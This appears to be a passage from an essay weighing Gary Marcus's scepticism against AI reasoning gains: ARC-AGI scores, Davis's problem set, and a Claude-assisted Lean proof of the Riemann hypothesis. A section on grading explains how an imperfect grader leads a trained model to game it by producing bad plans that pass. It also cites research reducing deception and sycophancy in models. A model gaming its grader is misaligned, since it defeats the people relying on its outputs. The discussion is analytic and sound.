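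Still, o1-preview more than doubled GPT-4o's score on the public puzzles and more than tripled it on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize holds back to detect models that have only learned the published set. o1-preview therefore improved on GPT-4o even on unfamiliar problems, but by far less than on mathematics exams, and it still performed poorly.

Three months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). By a later estimate, the first result cost about $26 a puzzle and the second about $4,560. Paying a person to solve one would cost roughly $5.

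OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The puzzles are meant for training, but ARC Prize had no version that hadn't been trained on them to compare, so nobody could tell how much of the score came from that training. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* noted that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one tested.

Chollet nevertheless thought that o3 was fundamentally different from earlier language models because it could combine stored procedures into a new one to solve an unfamiliar puzzle, while they could only retrieve and apply procedures they already had. He admitted that this was speculation about how o3 worked. He also warned that "passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", noting that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected o3 to score below 30% on the next version of the test,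 and a smart person to score over 95% without training.

### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

That next version, ARC-AGI-2, went unbeaten until this winter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03%. The entries were built for the competition and ran offline, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a general model copes with novelty. A system can evidently do quite well on these puzzles without being much use for anything else. A tiny model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, about 14 points more than o1-preview had scored on the easier first version.

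ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is harder to prepare for. It consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the controls and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with first-time human players. Models did very badly at first. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and still only 7.78% by July. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models often understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

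Then the scores jumped:

| Model (2026) | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard set-up held its models back. The complaint seems fair, since a person playing the game doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. The complaint also shows that OpenAI was paying close attention to this benchmark before GPT-6 Astra came out, and OpenAI may have trained for games of this type.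 It could not have trained on the semi-private games unless they had leaked.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reported that the model, with its reasoning preserved, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines. It did not call the model AGI, because the games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal.

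Marcus (2026) agreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, he called the result "great and impressive" but not proof of AGI, and said the key open question was how robust the ability is. He also claimed that his long campaign for symbols had been vindicated, because the model had written its own compact algebraic notation for the objects, their positions and the planned moves while playing.

Marcus has a point about the symbols. But he had wanted symbolic machinery added to neural networks, and in the standard set-up nobody supplied a notation or a program to process it. The model made up its own shorthand and kept it in its notes. If the system is an ordinary language model with more training, the result supports Marcus's view of what intelligence requires but counts against his view of what such networks can learn. As Marcus himself complained, OpenAI has published too little about the system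 to settle whether it is.

### Ernest Davis's 105 problems

Ernest Davis, a sceptic and computer scientist at New York University who wrote *Rebooting AI* with Marcus, may have run the fairest early test of o1-preview. In 2023, he and Scott Aaronson wrote 105 high-school and college-level science and mathematics problems and tried them on GPT-4 with plug-ins for calculation. Davis (2024), in *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*, gave the same problems to o1-preview.

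| Problems | Number | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical, by Davis | 32 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| Needing no calculation, by Davis | 53 | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Numerical, by Aaronson | 20 | 13 | 12 | 18 |

The GPT-4 columns count only completely correct answers. Overall, o1-preview got 90 right, while the better version of GPT-4 got 53. Davis compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with a calculator and access to Wikipedia.

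The count is slightly generous. Davis describes errors on three numerical problems that he did not list as wrong, and in one group of 12 he ran only three and assumed the results for the rest. The problems had also been online for a year, though he doubted that this mattered much. More importantly, he compared o1-preview with a version of GPT-4 from 13 months earlier, so some of the improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning training. Even so, two academics had made up these problems to suit their own tastes, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to target them. An improvement limited to famous benchmarks would not have shown up here. All the problems have definite answers, however, and Marcus expected o1 to do well on problems of that kind.

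Most of the remaining mistakes involved spatial reasoning. Several problems ask what an astronaut on the moon would see during an eclipse. o1-preview answered correctly for the near side, then gave the same answers for the far side, where the moon blocks the view of the Earth. It also ignored the Earth's rotation when working out the path of a satellite over the poles. The same weakness may have lowered its ARC-AGI score that month, since those puzzles are also spatial.

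o1-preview also reached some correct answers by questionable methods. When Davis asked whether a route through three cities runs clockwise, it applied a formula for areas on a flat map to the cities' latitudes and longitudes. This worked on the three routes he tried. He pointed out that it should fail for a trip from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth and back, which crosses the edge of the map, but he did not test that route.

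## Longer thinking, the Riemann hypothesis and fields without checkable answers

Noam Brown wrote that future versions of o1 might think for days or weeks, and that a new cancer drug, breakthrough batteries or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be worth the cost. "This is not realistic," Marcus replied, in a post that Tangermann quotes. He argued that a long run could at best suggest candidate drugs, which would still need clinical trials, and that battery research would still need lab work. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs neither, so there he objected to the reasoning itself, writing, "Longer processing times are unlikely to reach transcendent reasoning." That same week he called it highly speculative to expect amazing things from a month-long run.

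The mathematician Terence Tao tried o1 at the time, and Willison (2024) reposted his verdict. With plenty of hints and prodding, o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution, but it did not come up with the key ideas and made some non-trivial mistakes. He compared this to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one. Marcus's doubts about o1 itself were sensible, because nobody would expect a student like that to settle the Riemann hypothesis if given an extra month.

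### A partial result in August 2026

Bernhard Riemann posed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. The inputs are complex numbers, so each has a real and an imaginary part. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, every zero has a real part of ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from its expected value by much more than √*x*.

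In 2026 someone at Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann said they do, and Claude raised that figure to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 subordinate copies of itself check its approaches, while the people overseeing it did little more than tell it to keep going. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, thought the related question had needed "a new real idea" and that Claude seemed to have found one.

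This is fairly close to the kind of run Brown had imagined. A run that stopped after a few dozen failures would probably have found nothing, so the length of the run seems to have mattered, although Anthropic did not report a shorter one for comparison.

But Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis itself, and neither Maynard nor Anthropic expected its methods to lead to a proof. Even showing that 100% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line would not have proved the hypothesis, because an infinite set can contain exceptions that make up 0% of it.

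### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, with no accompanying paper. The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

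*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) summarises Alpöge's sketch of the argument. The argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proved an analogous statement for curves over finite fields. Stepanov's method relies on polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart among the whole numbers. Claude's idea was to imitate the method with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of carrying highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes. Alpöge credited this decisive step to Claude and admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the proof.

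Alpöge's own contribution came earlier. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints passages in which he describes seeing how to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guiding the work to the right analogous situation, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe". His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced, so the proof also built on a competitor's work.

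Alpöge works for Anthropic, whose shares had started trading the day before, so there is reason to be a little careful with his praise of Claude. But mathematicians rarely give away credit for the central idea of a famous proof.

### Marcus's reply

Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the news "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued against reading too much into it. He wrote that Alpöge's extensive guidance had been critical and that, as far as he could tell, current AI could not have produced the proof alone. The work also depended on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains more than two million lines of mathematics that people had formalised over years. Medicine has no comparable library, and Marcus presumed that Mathlib itself would be of little use in biology, business or robotics. He compared the proof to Deep Blue's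 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, an amazing feat that "didn't generalize to all that much else".

Marcus is probably right about the guidance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. In August, Claude had attempted the hypothesis with only encouragement and given up. But his description of a brilliant mathematician driving the process fits the first part of Alpöge's account better than the last.

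The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general language model. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the former physicist Matt von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to do a very hard particle physics calculation, which Claude did within about a month. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques or concepts. The chain of theta lifts looks like a new technique or concept, although experts who read Alpöge's sketch told Quanta Magazine that they couldn't make sense of it.

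In 2024, Marcus predicted that verifiable methods would help more with mathematics than with other fields. He later said that events had gone "exactly" as he predicted, but did not mention that he had also told Brown in 2024 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unrealistic.

That remark was wrong. Brown had written about future versions of o1, and 26 months later a reasoning model supplied the decisive idea for the proof. Hardly anyone else expected it so soon. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Tao had recently guessed 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected it in the 2040s as of July and in 2035 just before the announcement, though Mowshowitz adds that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date. Still, Brown had included the proof on his list in 2024, and Marcus said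 it didn't belong there.

It is unclear whether longer thinking deserves credit for the proof. Marcus was specifically criticizing the idea of running o1 for weeks or months, and o1 did not produce any such proof. The proof came after two years of newer models, and Alpöge spent months working back and forth with Claude instead of leaving it to run. The Riemann case does not compare a short run with a long one by the same model, so it does not refute Marcus's doubt about thinking time itself.

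### A famous problem without a human guide

The point about human guidance does not extend far beyond this proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that OpenAI had released hundreds of mathematical results in October, before the proof, most of them from a single prompt. On 2 December, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem.

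An invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of a space that a transformation maps into itself. In a finite-dimensional space, every linear transformation over the complex numbers has one because it has an eigenvector, and it maps the line through that vector into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains that mathematicians care about such subspaces because they can use them to break a transformation into simpler pieces. For decades they did not know whether the same holds in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where lengths and angles still make sense. (The precise question is about bounded operators and closed subspaces other than the zero subspace and the whole space.) In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class that need not have angles,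 but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces.

Claude also built a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic credited the result to an internal Claude research model, while its researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. Three separate proof checkers accepted the 3,753-line Lean version. The mathematician Cătălin Badea has written a walkthrough for human readers.

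Ten days earlier, Marcus had argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process. One counterexample in operator theory does not make Claude AGI, and because Anthropic chose which success to publish, readers cannot tell how often the model fails. But dependence on expert guidance can no longer be the reason for denying that these systems are AGI, at least in mathematics. Marcus's argument now has to rely on Lean and on the difference between mathematics and other fields.

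### Why checkable answers make training cheap

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts. If it makes 1,000 attempts, a program that can recognise a correct answer will pick out about ten good solutions without any human work. These solutions can serve as synthetic data, and reinforcement learning can strengthen whatever led to them.

Now suppose the task is to write a research plan, and the grader is a second model that passes every good plan but also 5% of the bad ones. If ten of 1,000 attempts are good, it passes those ten and about 50 bad ones. Five-sixths of the reward then goes to bad plans, and the model being trained learns to write bad plans that the grader passes. People could grade more carefully, but they are slow and expensive. The grader's errors matter much less on easy tasks. If half of the attempts were good, it would pass 500 good plans and 25 bad ones.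 An exact checker is therefore most valuable where success is rare, as it is in research.

A proof has no final answer that a program can compare with a key. Lean matters so much because it lets programs check proofs, including those in research mathematics.

Lean doesn't make all of mathematics checkable. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. In the Riemann project, the Lean code passed every check, but the prose version that Alpöge drafted with Claude ran past 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. The explanation came out badly, and no program can grade an explanation for clarity. Some of the length may be due to the argument itself, which Alpöge expects to become much shorter.

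### How Marcus's version of the argument changed

Marcus's tentative remark of September 2024 about synthetic data became a fuller argument that December. The day after OpenAI demonstrated o3, Marcus, in *o3, AGI, the art of the demo, and what you can expect*, pointed out that essentially everything it had shown was mathematics, coding or the puzzles of ARC-AGI. He had seen no evidence that o3 worked reliably on open-ended problems, for which nobody could create masses of synthetic examples in advance. He would wager at best that it would be reliable for some kinds of problems and not others. (He also took the name as a strong hint: if o3 were robust across most problems, OpenAI would have called it GPT-5.)

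A carefully selected demonstration is weak evidence either way, and Marcus knew that. In December 2024 he expected the method to work only on problems "somewhat predictable" enough for developers to prepare similar ones. By November 2026 he expected it to work only in fields with formal verification.

The Riemann hypothesis falls between these two lines. Anyone can verify a finished proof in Lean, but nobody could have prepared a stock of similar problems, because solving this one seemed to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Tao said in March that this was why mathematicians prized it. So the proof fits the later version of the argument but is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Marcus could reply that the proof recombines existing number theory, and it does draw on an enormous amount of it. But if a new combination of that kind counts as within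 distribution, the term excludes very little of what mathematicians do.

### Is Lean the symbolic half?

In 2025 Marcus argued that the success of models that use tools, such as programs they write and run, vindicates neurosymbolic AI. On this view the Riemann proof is another example. In his reply he called Lean a "special-purpose symbolic AI solving system".

Marcus has a good case if he is claiming only that networks do better with symbolic tools than without them. Anyone who wanted to know whether the Riemann proof was right needed Lean. One expert told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

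His older, stronger claim was that standard networks do not extrapolate reliably by themselves, so the symbolic part has to supply the abstract reasoning. Lean mainly checks steps that someone else proposes, and by Alpöge's account Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts. It is unclear how far Lean's feedback steered the search. But a human mathematician who checks a proof in Lean still gets credit for thinking of it, and it would be odd to treat Claude differently.

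### AI research with and without a score

If the checkable-answer argument is right, then within a single field, the same kind of model should do well on work that gets a reliable score and badly on the rest. AI safety research provides a rough test of this.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced the misbehaviour, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, a question no program can score. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November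 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

Marcus would predict this contrast, and the rerun is striking because the newer models are so much stronger at mathematics. But with only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%, so the original result was barely distinguishable from guessing, and the rerun doesn't necessarily mean that models have become worse. The two tasks also differ in more than whether their answers can be checked. The agents could try something, look at the result and try again, whereas a model comparing two proposals gets no feedback.

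Chen and colleagues' result also stretches the category of checkable work, because sycophancy can be measured but can't be checked as a proof can. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued that the methods behind the Riemann proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He and Marcus largely agree that these methods succeed on testable work. They disagree about how much important work is testable, and the alignment agents are some evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

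### Signs of transfer to open-ended work

Early reports on o1's writing were mixed. Ethan Mollick found it no better than its predecessor, according to The Decoder. But another user, Mehran Jalali, asked for a poem with particular rhyme schemes and word choices and thought o1 did better than every other language model he had tested. A program could check rhymes and required words, so this apparent exception might fit Marcus's rule. But Jalali was also praising the poem's skill, which is a matter of taste.

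The research itself is better evidence. In August, Claude switched from the question it had been given to a related one on which progress was possible. A proof checker can verify an answer, but it can't be used to judge which question is worth asking. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting mathematical research, rather than solve problems people give it. The safety agents also had to come up with methods before anyone could measure whether they worked, and they did this better than experienced people.

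Some judgement that nobody can mark directly does seem to improve along with the checkable kind, at least when it serves a goal that a program or a measurement can eventually confirm. That is more than one would expect from Marcus's argument. But this evidence doesn't cover work that can never be confirmed in this way, such as a history essay or advice to a friend. Williams raises the possibility of models that solve the toughest mathematics problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. A direct test would train a model only on problems with checkable answers, then have people compare its essays and advice with those it wrote before the training, without knowing which was which. OpenAI's launch comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o was a loose version of this test, and raters saw no gain on some language tasks, although o1-preview was the first model of its kind.

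### Drugs and batteries

Marcus's objection to Brown's other two examples applied however well a model reasons. Somebody has to give even the best candidate drug to patients and wait for the results. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof the day after its release, but no clinical trial can be that fast.

Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but about 41% reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers concluded that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing. Marcus made a similar point to Brown in 2024, when he said that running a model for longer would at best produce new candidates.

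The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and it covers science in general, not drugs or batteries. A longer backlog is also a sign that AI is helping people produce hypotheses, and some of these may be better than those they would otherwise have tested. Better hypotheses would make each trial more likely to succeed, even if it took just as long, but we can't tell from the size of the backlog whether that is happening.
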